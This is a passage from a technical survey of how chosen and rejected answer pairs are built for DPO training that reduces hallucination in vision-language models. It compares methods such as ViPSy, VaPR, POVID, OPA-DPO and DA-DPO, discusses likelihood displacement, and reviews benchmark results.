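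The model then writes eight new descriptions from the photograph and the cue. Qwen2.5-VL 72B picks the description that fits the photograph best as the chosen answer and the one that fits worst as the rejected answer. In one pair, the chosen answer correctly places a bicycle near the left of the scene, while the rejected one places it on the right and mentions a second bicycle that isn't there. During DPO, the model's input is only the photograph and the original prompt, so it has to learn to describe the image without the cue.

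Training on 7,000 pairs reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5 7B's descriptions that contained a hallucination from 51.3% to 4.0% on Object HalBench and from 36.8% to 9.6% on AMBER. Nam and Jeong then had other models write the eight descriptions but kept the same method for making the cues. The score in the table is the average of five hallucination measures from the two benchmarks, and lower is better.

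| Writer of both answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 25.24 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 3.72 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B, without the cue | 7.14 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 11.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.64 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 16.00 |

This is strong evidence for using the model's own answers. Even without the cue, they worked better than answers that much stronger models wrote with it. The stronger models' answers may have worked less well because the model was unlikely to write them, but also because their pairs contained too few errors. If GPT-5 mini writes eight accurate descriptions, even the worst of them may contain no error, and the model then learns about detail or style from the pair. The experiment also replaces both answers at once, so it can't show whether the chosen or the rejected one matters more.

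Newer models gained much less from ViPSy. The same average fell from 9.48 to 8.16 for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, from 8.66 to 6.78 for InternVL3.5 8B and from 11.52 to 8.70 for Kimi-VL-A3B. These are reductions of 14% to 24%, compared with 85% for LLaVA-1.5 7B.

### P2-DPO: better and worse views of the image

P2-DPO also gets both answers from the model being trained, but instead of using a judge to compare them, it changes what the model can see and assumes that a better view leads to a better answer. Zhang and colleagues build two kinds of pairs from the images and questions in RLHF-V's dataset, without the human corrections.

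For one kind of preference pair, the model's attention shows which region of the image matters for the question. The model writes the chosen answer from the full image plus an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected answer from an image with that region partly erased. For the other kind, the rejected answer comes from a noisy image. The chosen answer comes from the clean image, with a decoding method that favours words whose probability drops when the image is noisy. A filter removes pairs with disfluent answers and pairs whose answers differ too much or too little in log-probability under the reference model.

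Zhang and colleagues support their on-policy argument with a measure called implicit preference strength, which averages −58.5 for RLHF-V's pairs and 12.4 and 45.6 for their own two kinds of pairs. They interpret a large negative value as a gap that is hard to close with DPO. The measure appears to be the chosen answer's log-probability minus the rejected one's. If so, it is positive when the model already prefers the chosen answer and negative when it prefers the rejected one. A pair with a negative value may be harder to learn, but the model can also learn more from it. The filter selects pairs by this difference, which probably explains part of the contrast between the averages.

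The table compares the untrained models with versions trained using DPO on RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs and versions trained using P2-DPO. It gives the share of AMBER descriptions that contain a hallucination, followed by the MMHal-Bench score.

| Model | No training | DPO on RLHF-V | P2-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 36.4%, 1.97 | 34.5%, 2.08 | 26.7%, 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 39.1%, 3.38 | 39.5%, 3.41 | 38.2%, 3.49 |
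| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 29.0%, 3.47 | 29.3%, 3.63 | 24.9%, 3.94 |

P2-DPO is better throughout, but much of its advantage may come from its added calibration loss. Like an image-contrast loss, this makes the chosen answer more likely with the enlarged view than with the region erased. Without it, LLaVA-1.5 7B hallucinated in 33.1% of its AMBER descriptions, little better than the 34.5% with RLHF-V's pairs. The full method's rate is 29.3% in the ablation instead of 26.7%, so small differences between these results aren't reliable.

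### Stored and fresh answers

As training changes the model, even its own stored answers can become outdated. In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues compared training LLaVA-1.6 7B on stored pairs with training it on fresh ones. In the fresh version, the model wrote new answers to the same prompts throughout training, and LLaVA-1.6 34B ranked them. A mixed version used stored and fresh pairs equally often.

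| Prompts | Pairs | POPE | MMHal-Bench, judged with the image | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | No training | 86.41 | 2.71 | 78.96 | 43.94 |
| POVID | Stored | 88.09 | 3.07 | 78.63 | 40.60 |
| POVID | Fresh | 86.49 | 2.94 | 82.61 | 43.26 |
| POVID | Mixed | 88.03 | 3.10 | 82.75 | 42.80 |
| RLHF-V | Stored | 83.86 | 3.26 | 70.58 | 37.16 |
| RLHF-V | Fresh | 85.40 | 3.27 | 79.66 | 41.01 |
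| RLHF-V | Mixed | 85.57 | 3.16 | 78.46 | 41.10 |

With POVID's prompts, the stored pairs did better than fresh ones on POPE and MMHal-Bench, perhaps because GPT-4V wrote their errors to teach the model about hallucination, while two fresh samples may differ in ways unrelated to it. With RLHF-V's prompts, fresh pairs were about equal on MMHal-Bench and better on the other three tests. This pattern fits the on-policy argument, since POVID's chosen answers come from LLaVA's own fine-tuning data and RLHF-V's are corrections of other models' answers. But the fresh pairs also had a different judge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using fresh answers.

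BDHS is a cleaner test of age, because the chosen answers and the method of producing errors stay the same. Writing the rejected answers during training instead of beforehand raised the MMHal-Bench score from 2.71 to 2.99 (see the earlier table). POPE hardly changed, and LLaVA-Bench fell by 1.3 points. That drop may be noise, because the untrained model's LLaVA-Bench score differs by almost 2 points between the two experiments.

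### When pairs go stale, and what new ones cost

A stored pair becomes less useful once the model no longer makes the error in the rejected answer. This does little harm, because the pair's weight in training usually shrinks too. The larger problem is that the dataset has no pairs for errors that become common later. For example, a model may stop describing bicycles that aren't in the image but start getting the colour of real ones wrong.

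How quickly stored answers go out of date depends on how much training changes the model. If the divergences for LLaVA-1.5 7B also held for its own descriptions, a typical 100-token answer from the DPO-trained model would be about 50 times less likely under the original model. After OPA-DPO's fine-tuning stage, the factor would be about a trillion. Stored answers may therefore stay fairly up to date through one DPO run that changes the model little, but fine-tuning can make them out of date before DPO starts. OPA-DPO's rejected answers come from the model before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning removes a third of that model's hallucinations on AMBER. Sampling new rejected answers after fine-tuning would target the errors that remain.

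Several methods update their preference pairs as training proceeds. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* repeats its sampling and labelling in rounds, while Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OViP*, build new contrasts during training from the model's current hallucinations. Producing and judging the answers takes most of the time. In RLAIF-V, it took eight times as long as the training.

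ViPSy would take more computation to repeat in full. If each image yields one pair, 7,000 pairs require 56,000 generated pictures, 112,000 descriptions by the model in training and about 70,000 calls to the 72-billion-parameter judge. A developer could avoid most of this work by reusing the cues, since the objects in a photograph stay the same when the model changes. A new round would then need 56,000 descriptions and 7,000 judge calls. Nam and Jeong built their pairs only once and didn't test whether a second round helps.

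## How different the two answers should be

Two answers the model could plausibly write may differ in one word or in every sentence. For the photograph of four planes, the chosen answer is "There are four planes visible in the image." The first three rejected answers below come from Wadhawan and colleagues, and the last is invented. The middle column gives the edit distance, the fewest word insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the chosen answer into the rejected one.

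| Rejected answer | Edit distance | What the model can learn |
|---|---|---|
| There are six planes visible in the image. | 1 | Prefer "four" to "six" |
| There are seven planes visible in the sky in the image (plus seven more words about the white trail of each plane). | 11 | Prefer "four" to "seven", or write less |
| Five planes can be seen in the image. | 5 | Prefer "four" to "five", or begin with "There are" |
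| There are four planes in the image. | 1 | Add the word "visible" |

The answer with six planes is a hard negative. In the longer answer, the wrong number is only one of 18 words. Training can make this answer much less likely by teaching the model to end the sentence sooner, without teaching it to count. If the planes do leave white trails, the pair also penalises a true detail. With the rephrased answer, the model can similarly learn to avoid the sentence structure instead of learning to count.

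The near-copy is correct, so rejecting it is a labelling mistake. Because it has the same edit distance as the hard negative, a small edit distance can't show that a pair is good.

### Length and style in five datasets

Wadhawan and colleagues measured how much the two answers differ in VaPR and four earlier datasets. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, is the average length of the rejected answers minus that of the chosen ones.

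| Dataset | Edit distance | Edit distance, long answers only | Average length gap in tokens | Rejected minus chosen, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaPR | 6 | 19 | 3 | −1 |
| POVID | 30 | 53 | 16 | +3 |
| HA-DPO | 49 | 65 | 18 | +6 |
| RLAIF-V | 62 | 76 | 15 | 0 |
| CSR | 97 | 97 | 27 | +9 |

Part of the spread in the second column comes from answer length, because a long description has more words to change. CSR contains only answers of more than 100 tokens, while most of VaPR's are short. Among long answers alone, the datasets rank in nearly the same order, but the differences between them are smaller.

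The average length gap doesn't show which answer is longer, so it is of little use for judging whether a model can identify the chosen answer by its length. In RLAIF-V, the two answers differ by 15 tokens on average, but the chosen one is longer about as often as the rejected one, and the differences cancel out. A model therefore can't lower its loss on these pairs by writing shorter or longer answers in general. POVID has a similar average gap, but the rejected answer is longer in 76% of its pairs and in 90% of those with short answers, so writing shorter answers would lower the loss on most pairs. In VaPR, the chosen answer is longer in 21% of pairs, by 10 tokens on average. The remaining pairs differ by about one token, and many of them probably have equal lengths.

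The version of VaPR that Qwen3-32B edited has an edit distance of 10 and a length gap of 6 tokens, both still far below the other datasets. However, Qwen3-32B sometimes failed to change related details together, whereas GPT-4o could turn a bathroom with a bathtub into a kitchen with an oven. A model could then spot the wrong answer from its text alone. This problem was worst in captions and abstract reasoning questions, so Wadhawan and colleagues left them out of this version.

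### Why the training curves differ

Wadhawan and colleagues also compared how LLaVA-1.5 7B learns from three kinds of pairs: 10,000 from VaPR, 17,000 from POVID, and SIMA-style pairs, whose answers the model wrote and judged itself. Reward accuracy quickly reached 100% with POVID's pairs, rose more slowly and stayed below 100% with VaPR's, and remained around 50% with the SIMA-style pairs.

Their explanation starts from the reference model. For each pair, let $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ be the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one under the reference model, and let $\Delta_\theta$ be the same difference under the model in training. The margin is then

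$$M = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

POVID's $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ was larger than VaPR's, so its rejected answers were already less likely before training. Wadhawan and colleagues attribute this to differences in style and length, and conclude that the model overfits to these differences. SIMA's $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ was close to zero, which in their view removes the reference model's restraining influence.

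The formula doesn't support either use of $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$. Before training, $\Delta_\theta$ equals $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ for every pair, so all margins start at 0. Suppose $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is 30 for one pair and 0 for another. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\Delta_\theta$ must rise by 20 to reach a margin of 2 in both cases, from 30 to 50 for the first pair and from 0 to 20 for the second. The first pair therefore starts no closer to that margin, and the reference model constrains both pairs equally.

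A larger $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ can also result from length alone. If each token has an average probability of 0.8, an answer with 13 extra tokens has a log-probability about 2.9 lower, even if its style is the same.

There is another reason why POVID's pairs may still offer a shortcut. Reward accuracy counts only whether a margin is positive, however small. If most rejected answers share a feature, such as extra length or a phrase GPT-4V often uses, one small change in the model can make nearly all margins positive at once. VaPR's pairs share fewer such features, so the model has to learn about planes, colours and floors separately. But POVID's errors may also be easier to see in the image. High reward accuracy on training pairs fits both explanations, but testing the model on POVID pairs with the images removed would distinguish them.

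SIMA's curve has a more mechanical cause. About 20% of its pairs contain two identical answers, whose margin is always 0. If these count as failures, the reward accuracy can't exceed 80%, and an overall accuracy of 50% means the model orders 62.5% of the other pairs correctly. Many of those pairs contain nearly identical answers, so the model's judgment of which is better is often close to arbitrary, and such labels give training no consistent direction.

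The trained models differed as well. The table gives scores on LLaVA-Bench, followed by NaturalBench.

| Pairs | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 64.8, 12.7 | 92.5, 30.8 |
| SIMA's method | 68.5, 12.9 | 90.1, 30.5 |
| POVID | 67.2, 13.2 | 90.9, 31.1 |
| VaPR | 74.4, 14.0 | 93.6, 32.0 |

VaPR's pairs gave the best results on both models, although on POPE they lowered LLaVA-1.5 7B's score from 85.9 to 85.2. The datasets also differ in their questions and chosen answers, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of smaller edits.

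### When both answers become less likely

Very similar answers are also risky, because DPO may make the chosen answer less likely along with the rejected one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. This is harmless if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, but the probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning.

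Pal and colleagues, who proposed a modified loss called DPO-Positive in 2024, suggested that a small edit distance between the two answers is one cause of the chosen answer becoming less likely during DPO training. This can happen through the words after the edit. Suppose the model gives "planes" a probability of 0.95 after "There are four" and 0.90 after "There are six". The gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is one minus its probability, so DPO pushes the score of "planes" up by 0.05 in the chosen answer and down by 0.10 in the rejected one. Both pushes are then multiplied by the pair's weight.

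The same weights compute the score for "planes" in both answers, and the two contexts differ by only one word. To the extent that the model represents the contexts alike, both pushes act on both answers, and the net push on "planes" is −0.05. The word then becomes less likely in the chosen answer too, whereas it would become more likely after "four" if the model treated the contexts separately. The effect is small for one word, but it can recur at every later word to which the model assigns a higher probability in the correct version.

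The edited word can also lose probability. A language model computes a word's raw score as the inner product of a vector for that word and a vector $h$ that represents the context, including the image. Training on "four" against "six" moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{four}} - W_{\text{six}}$, where $W$ stands for a word's vector. The score of any word $z$ then changes in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\; W_{\text{four}} - W_{\text{six}} \rangle$$

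As a toy example, let the vector for "four" be (2, 0), "six" be (2, −1) and "two" be (1, 2). Subtracting "six" from "four" gives (0, 1), because the part they share cancels. If $h$ moves by 0.3 in this direction, the score of "four" doesn't change, the score of "six" falls by 0.3, and the score of "two" rises by 0.6.

| | "four" | "six" | "two" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 70.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
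| After the update | 61.5% | 6.5% | 32.0% |

The probability of "four" relative to "six" has increased, so the loss has fallen, but the correct answer has itself become less likely. Most of the lost probability went to a word that isn't in the pair. In real training the word vectors also change, which can reduce the effect.

### Evidence from text-only models

Razin and colleagues produced displacement with only one prompt and two single-word answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single random prompt. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

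| Model | Chosen and rejected word | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No", "Never" | 85% → 1% | Mainly forms of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No", "Never" | 65% → 44% | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure", "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes", "No" | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |

When the two words had similar meanings, some of the probability went to words with the opposite meaning. When they were "Yes" and "No", the words that gained probability meant the same as the chosen one. Single-word pairs for yes-or-no questions about images also contrast "Yes" with "No", so displacement may do little harm there, although a text-only experiment can't establish that.

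For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score. It adds up the context vectors at all positions of each answer. With $H_w$ as the sum for the chosen answer and $H_l$ as the sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

A higher score predicts more displacement. In an experiment on UltraFeedback, a large text dataset, the pairs were ranked by this score and models were trained on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained some in the groups with the lowest scores. When the same pairs were ranked by edit distance instead, the chosen answers became more likely in almost every group, and a small distance didn't predict displacement.

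This is evidence against using edit distance as a general warning sign. It is weaker evidence about one-word edits, because UltraFeedback's answers come from various language models and few of its pairs are likely to be near-copies. The CHES score also depends strongly on length. If every position had the same context vector, two equally long answers would score 0, and the score would be positive whenever the rejected answer was longer. High-scoring pairs in UltraFeedback did often have a longer rejected answer. By this measure, VaPR's pairs might carry less risk than POVID's, even though VaPR's edits are smaller.

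Displacement made a model less safe in an experiment by Razin and colleagues. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe request, and labeled refusals as preferred over other answers. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the pair contrasted two good answers. DPO was meant only to teach the model to refuse, but it lowered the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Similar harm seems possible with images if many pairs contain two correct descriptions.

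Vision-language models can show displacement too, as InternVL2-8B did after ordinary DPO on its reasoning solutions. Those solutions were long and independently written, so the result doesn't show whether small edits cause displacement. VaPR's training curves don't show whether it occurred, because reward accuracy depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Its benchmark results show no sign of severe damage. On CV-Bench's counting questions, where one-word edits should matter most, LLaVA-1.5 7B improved from 54.3% to 57.2% and Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 68.5% to 69.2%, while Qwen2-VL 7B fell from 67.0% to 66.6%.

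### Keeping the chosen answer likely

One remedy is to add a supervised fine-tuning loss for the chosen answer, as MPO does. DPO-Positive instead puts a penalty inside the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\rho(y_w,m) - \rho(y_l,m) - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\rho(y_w,m)\big)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is again an answer's log-ratio. The penalty is zero as long as the chosen answer is at least as likely as before training. In the earlier example with log-ratios of −5 and −25, the ordinary DPO loss was 0.127. With $\lambda = 5$, the expression inside $\sigma$ falls from 2 to −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.974, so training pushes the chosen answer's probability back up.

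Another remedy is to remove the pairs that cause the problem. In the safety experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores. This raised the refusal rate more than adding a supervised fine-tuning loss did. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the refusal rate fell when they kept more.

These remedies can lower performance on other tasks. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, compared them on the text-only Llama-3-8B, using UltraFeedback and the benchmark AlpacaEval 2. Ordinary DPO had a length-corrected win rate of 9.4%, compared with 4.5% for DPO-Positive and 4.3% for DPO with an added supervised loss. Filtering by CHES score resulted in 8.1% when 90% of the pairs were kept and 6.2% when half were. Displacement is often harmless in general conversation, so preventing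 it may bring little benefit there.

### Giving difficult pairs more influence

If easy pairs offer shortcuts, a developer can try to reduce their influence instead of rewriting them. *DA-DPO* (Qiu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) estimates each pair's difficulty in two ways. The first uses CLIP to measure how much better the chosen answer matches the image than the rejected one. The second uses LLaVA-1.5 7B to compute the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, which equals $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ when that model is also the one being trained. A pair counts as easy if it has a large gap in favour of the chosen answer.

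The method converts each gap $g$ to a number between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_g$ of the whole dataset:

$$\hat g = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma_g}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. It then averages the two numbers, giving more weight to whichever model more often ranks the chosen answer higher, and adds 1. The result, $\hat\beta$, lies between 1 for the hardest pairs and 2 for the easiest, and multiplies the margin:

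$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DA-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\hat\beta M)$$

Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving less weight to easy pairs, but that is true only later in training. The gradient of the loss contains the factor $\hat\beta\,\sigma(-\hat\beta M)$, which starts out larger for easy pairs:

| Margin $M$ | Hardest pair, $\hat\beta = 1$ | Easiest pair, $\hat\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
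| 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

An easy pair has up to twice the influence of a hard one at first, and less once its margin exceeds about 0.88. The model therefore learns the easy pairs quickly, after which they have little effect on training.

The experiments used 180,000 pairs from BPO, an existing dataset whose rejected answers come from weakened images and from errors that a language model inserted.

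| Model | Training | Object HalBench, descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER Hal | AMBER coverage | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | None | 54.7% | 36.4% | 51.0% | 66.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DPO | 43.3% | 35.7% | 58.4% | 57.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | DA-DPO | 39.7% | 28.0% | 57.4% | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | None | 41.3% | 70.4% | 74.8% | 75.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | DPO | 34.3% | 59.0% | 66.5% | 73.7 |
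| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | DA-DPO | 28.0% | 51.8% | 64.1% | 75.6 |

DA-DPO reduced hallucination more than DPO and preserved most of the score on SEED-Bench, a general test of image understanding. For LLaVA-1.5 7B, the DPO results come from a model that BPO's developers released, so the two training runs may differ in other ways.

The multiplier averages about 1.5 over a dataset, so it also raises DA-DPO's average $\beta$ from 0.2 to about 0.3. A larger $\beta$ keeps a model closer to its starting point, which could by itself explain some of the better SEED-Bench scores. Ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.3$ would be the right comparison.

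Removing the easiest pairs altogether worked less well, so they evidently contained something useful. After Qiu and colleagues dropped 10%, 25% or 50% of them, LLaVA-1.5 7B hallucinated in 39.0%, 38.3% and 42.7% of its Object HalBench descriptions, and its SEED-Bench score fell to between 50 and 52.

They also split the dataset into quarters by the size of the gap and ran ordinary DPO on each. In each cell, the first number is the share of Object HalBench descriptions that contain a hallucination, and the second is the same share for AMBER.

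| Gap between the answers | Quarters by CLIP | Quarters by LLaVA's log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 41.3%, 37.6% | 46.7%, 35.4% |
| Second smallest | 43.0%, 37.5% | 42.3%, 32.3% |
| Second largest | 51.0%, 37.9% | 48.3%, 30.5% |
| Largest | 52.7%, 38.9% | 46.3%, 32.4% |

With CLIP's ranking, harder pairs clearly worked better on Object HalBench but made almost no difference on AMBER. With LLaVA's ranking, there was no steady trend, and the hardest quarter was the worst on AMBER. Qiu and colleagues suspect that this quarter contains many rejected answers that are actually correct. The same suspicion should apply to CLIP's hardest quarter, yet that quarter gave the best Object HalBench result in its column.

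### Small differences in rating

Pang and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion with text-only models. They measured a pair's difficulty by the difference between the ratings language models had given its two answers. They drew three sets of 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, one each with large, medium and small rating differences. DPO on Llama-3-8B worked best with the large differences and worst with the small ones, which also led to lower reward accuracy and slower learning.

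Pairs with smaller rating differences tended to be further apart in an embedding space, where texts with similar meanings should lie close together, so a small rating difference doesn't mean similar wording. The finding therefore concerns answers of similar quality, and provides little evidence about hard negatives like VaPR's, in which one answer is right and the other wrong.

The MixDPO method sorts the pairs from the largest rating difference to the smallest. It runs DPO on most of them, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers for the rest. The table gives Llama-3-8B's win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for different switch points.

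| Pairs for supervised fine-tuning | Win rate, corrected for length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| Rating difference below 0.5 | 14.4% | 36.7% |
| Rating difference below 1.0 | 6.5% | 25.5% |
| Rating difference below 1.5 | 3.8% | 2.6% |

Using about 7,400 of the roughly 60,000 pairs this way helped considerably, but using more pairs this way removed the benefit. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, MixDPO won 16.6% of comparisons, compared with 20.4% for ordinary DPO. Supervised fine-tuning also suits some datasets better than others. On VaPR's chosen answers, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL 7B's MM-Vet score from 71.0 to 59.0, while DPO on the full pairs raised it to 72.4.

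### The quality of each answer

A rating difference of 2 can separate a good answer from an excellent one or a terrible answer from a poor one. To test whether the overall quality of a pair matters, Pang and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs in which both answers had the same high rating and 2,000 in which both had the same low rating. After DPO, Llama-3-8B's corrected win rate was 2.7% with the high-rated pairs and 2.9% with the low-rated ones. For Mistral-7B, the rates were 4.2% and 3.3%. These differences are too small to show a clear effect. Because the two answers in each pair were rated equally, the experiment also doesn't show whether overall quality matters when one answer is better than the other.

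Some experiments on vision-language models changed only one of the two answers. Higher-quality chosen answers brought no clear benefit when Amirloo and colleagues compared answers from GPT-4V with answers from LLaVA-1.5 7B, or when human corrections replaced the model's own answers in the RLAIF-V experiments. Beyond a certain point, the quality of the chosen answer seems to matter less than how well it fits the model and the rejected answer.

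Changing only the rejected answers made a clearer difference for InternVL2-8B. None of these experiments tested every combination of chosen and rejected answer quality, so they don't show whether a very good chosen answer can make up for a poor rejected one.

### Difficult or mislabelled?

Researchers disagree about difficult pairs largely because they use one word for different measurements. The table shows these measurements for the hard negative with six planes and for the near-copy that is also correct.

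| Difference between chosen and rejected answer | "There are six planes visible in the image." | "There are four planes in the image." |
|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 1 | 1 |
| The model's log-probabilities | Small if the model often miscounts | Probably small |
| CLIP's match with the image | Probably small | Probably small |
| Rating by an accurate judge | Large | None |

Of these measures, only the judge's rating reliably separates useful pairs from mislabelled ones. The others are lowest, or even negative, when the model or CLIP scores the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. This can happen because the model tends to make the mistake in the rejected answer, which makes the pair especially valuable, or because the rejected answer is better, which makes the pair harmful. Giving more weight to all such pairs therefore increases the influence of both the useful and the mislabelled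 ones.

Ratings are less reliable for ordering two answers when the true difference between them is small. Suppose each rating has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1. If one answer deserves a rating 3 points above the other, the judge reverses their order only 2% of the time, but if the true difference is 0.5, the judge reverses it 36% of the time. Many of the small-difference pairs in UltraFeedback may therefore have the wrong label. Making the worse answer by editing a correct one to contradict it avoids this uncertainty.

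Even then, some pairs fail, as 3% did in the human check of VaPR. Checking the pairs that are hardest for the model would be an efficient way to find such cases, since mislabelled pairs should be more common among them.

A rejected answer is likely to be informative if it passes these checks:

- It is false for this image, and a judge with access to the image has confirmed this without knowing which answer is the rejected one.
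- The chosen answer is correct on the same point, so the pair contrasts the error with the truth.
- The model in training gives the error a reasonable probability.
- The two answers use the same wording and sentence structure except where the content differs, and the details within each answer fit together.
- Across the dataset, the rejected answers are not consistently longer or shorter than the chosen ones. The direction of the difference matters more than its average size.
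- A text-only model can't tell which answer is the chosen one. If it can, the pairs contain a shortcut that doesn't require the image.
- During training, the chosen answer's log-probability doesn't fall steadily. If it does, the developer can add a supervised fine-tuning loss or remove the pairs responsible.

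## How the choice of pairs changes the trained model

Most papers on preference pairs report gains from their own tests, and these gains are hard to compare because the prompts, images and judges differ. Two groups have instead run the same tests on the released models of several methods. Both compared methods on LLaVA-1.5 7B, but their results favour different methods.

### Two comparisons on LLaVA-1.5 7B

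Yang and colleagues, who developed OPA-DPO, tested the models with greedy decoding. The table shows the share of descriptions that contain a hallucination on AMBER and Object HalBench, and the score on MMHal-Bench.

| Training | Training samples | AMBER Hal | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7% | 55.7% | 2.01 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 122,000 | 46.6% | 58.0% | 1.88 |
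| HA-DPO | 6,000 | 35.6% | 54.0% | 1.89 |
| POVID | 17,000 | 34.3% | 50.7% | 2.08 |
| RLAIF-V | 16,000 | 16.2% | 16.0% | 3.00 |
| OPA-DPO | 4,800 | 11.6% | 13.0% | 2.83 |

HA-DPO and POVID hardly changed the hallucination rate on AMBER. Across 1,004 images, the number of descriptions with hallucinations differed from the original model's by about nine for HA-DPO and four for POVID. RLAIF-V cut the rate by more than half, and OPA-DPO cut it by two thirds with less than a third as many samples as RLAIF-V. RLAIF-V and OPA-DPO use the model's own answers as the rejected text, whereas GPT-4 or GPT-4V wrote or rewrote most of the rejected text in HA-DPO and POVID. This pattern fits the idea that rejected answers should contain errors the model itself makes, but the methods also differ in other ways. OPA-DPO adds a fine-tuning stage and two further losses, and RLAIF-V updates its model over several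 rounds.

Wadhawan and colleagues tested mostly other abilities. POPE scores in their table are F1 scores.

| Training | LLaVA-Bench | CV-Bench | POPE | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8 | 62.1 | 85.9 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | 58.7 | 35.1 | 79.8 | 7.8 |
| HA-DPO | 69.8 | 62.0 | 83.5 | 13.5 |
| POVID | 70.1 | 62.3 | 86.0 | 13.1 |
| SIMA | 66.4 | 60.1 | 85.8 | 12.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 73.1 | 59.8 | 78.9 | 12.9 |
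| CSR | 69.5 | 61.1 | 86.2 | 13.4 |
| VaPR | 76.2 | 62.9 | 85.4 | 14.5 |

In this comparison, RLAIF-V has the lowest POPE and CV-Bench scores of the DPO methods, and POVID scores slightly above the untrained model on every test. VaPR scores highest on three of the four tests. Neither comparison includes both VaPR and OPA-DPO, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is better.

### Why the rankings differ

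Training on RLAIF-V's pairs, which favor cautious answers, lowers the hallucination rate on AMBER but leads to more wrong answers to POPE's questions about objects that are present. VaPR's pairs include thousands of questions about counting, positions and distances, which CV-Bench tests.

The two groups agree fairly well where they measure the same thing. Yang and colleagues report accuracy and precision on POPE's adversarial questions, which imply an F1 score of 84.1 for the untrained model, 83.9 for POVID and 78.3 for RLAIF-V. Wadhawan and colleagues, who averaged over all three types of POPE question, found 85.9, 86.0 and 78.9. In both sets of results, the score hardly changes with POVID and clearly falls with RLAIF-V. Both groups' tables can therefore be correct even when a model does very well in one and badly in the other.

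LLaVA-Bench is an exception. Both groups used a test of that name, but the changes from the untrained model don't match:

| Training | Yang and colleagues | Wadhawan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| None (score) | 83.0 | 64.8 |
| LLaVA-RLHF | +5.9 | −6.1 |
| HA-DPO | −1.6 | +5.0 |
| POVID | +1.3 | +5.3 |
| RLAIF-V | +0.5 | +8.3 |

LLaVA-RLHF is the best method in one column and the worst in the other. The scores before training are so far apart that the groups probably used different question sets or different judges. Wadhawan and colleagues used the "in-the-wild" version of LLaVA-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge. They used a fixed version of GPT-4 because OpenAI changes and withdraws versions over time.

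Training settings matter as well. Wadhawan and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on POVID's 17,000 pairs with their own settings. Their model scored 67.2 on LLaVA-Bench, while POVID's released model scored 70.1, so theirs had less than half of the released model's gain over the original LLaVA-1.5 7B. The released model may have done better because it had additional training with noisy images. Wadhawan and colleagues also used the same number of training steps for every dataset, which meant fewer passes through POVID's pairs than through VaPR's 10,000 and may have lowered the score.

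### POVID in its own paper and in later tests

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, POVID roughly halved the share of descriptions with a hallucination. They also claim an average improvement of 12.4% over other preference methods. Later tests found smaller effects. The HII-DPO paper, by a different group from OPA-DPO's, also includes POVID in its comparison.

| Test | POVID paper | HII-DPO paper | OPA-DPO paper |
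|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions with a hallucination | 66.8% → 31.8% (CHAIR) | 52.7% → 33.4% (Object HalBench) | 55.7% → 50.7% (Object HalBench) |
| AMBER Hal | – | 35.5% → 28.7% | 34.7% → 34.3% |
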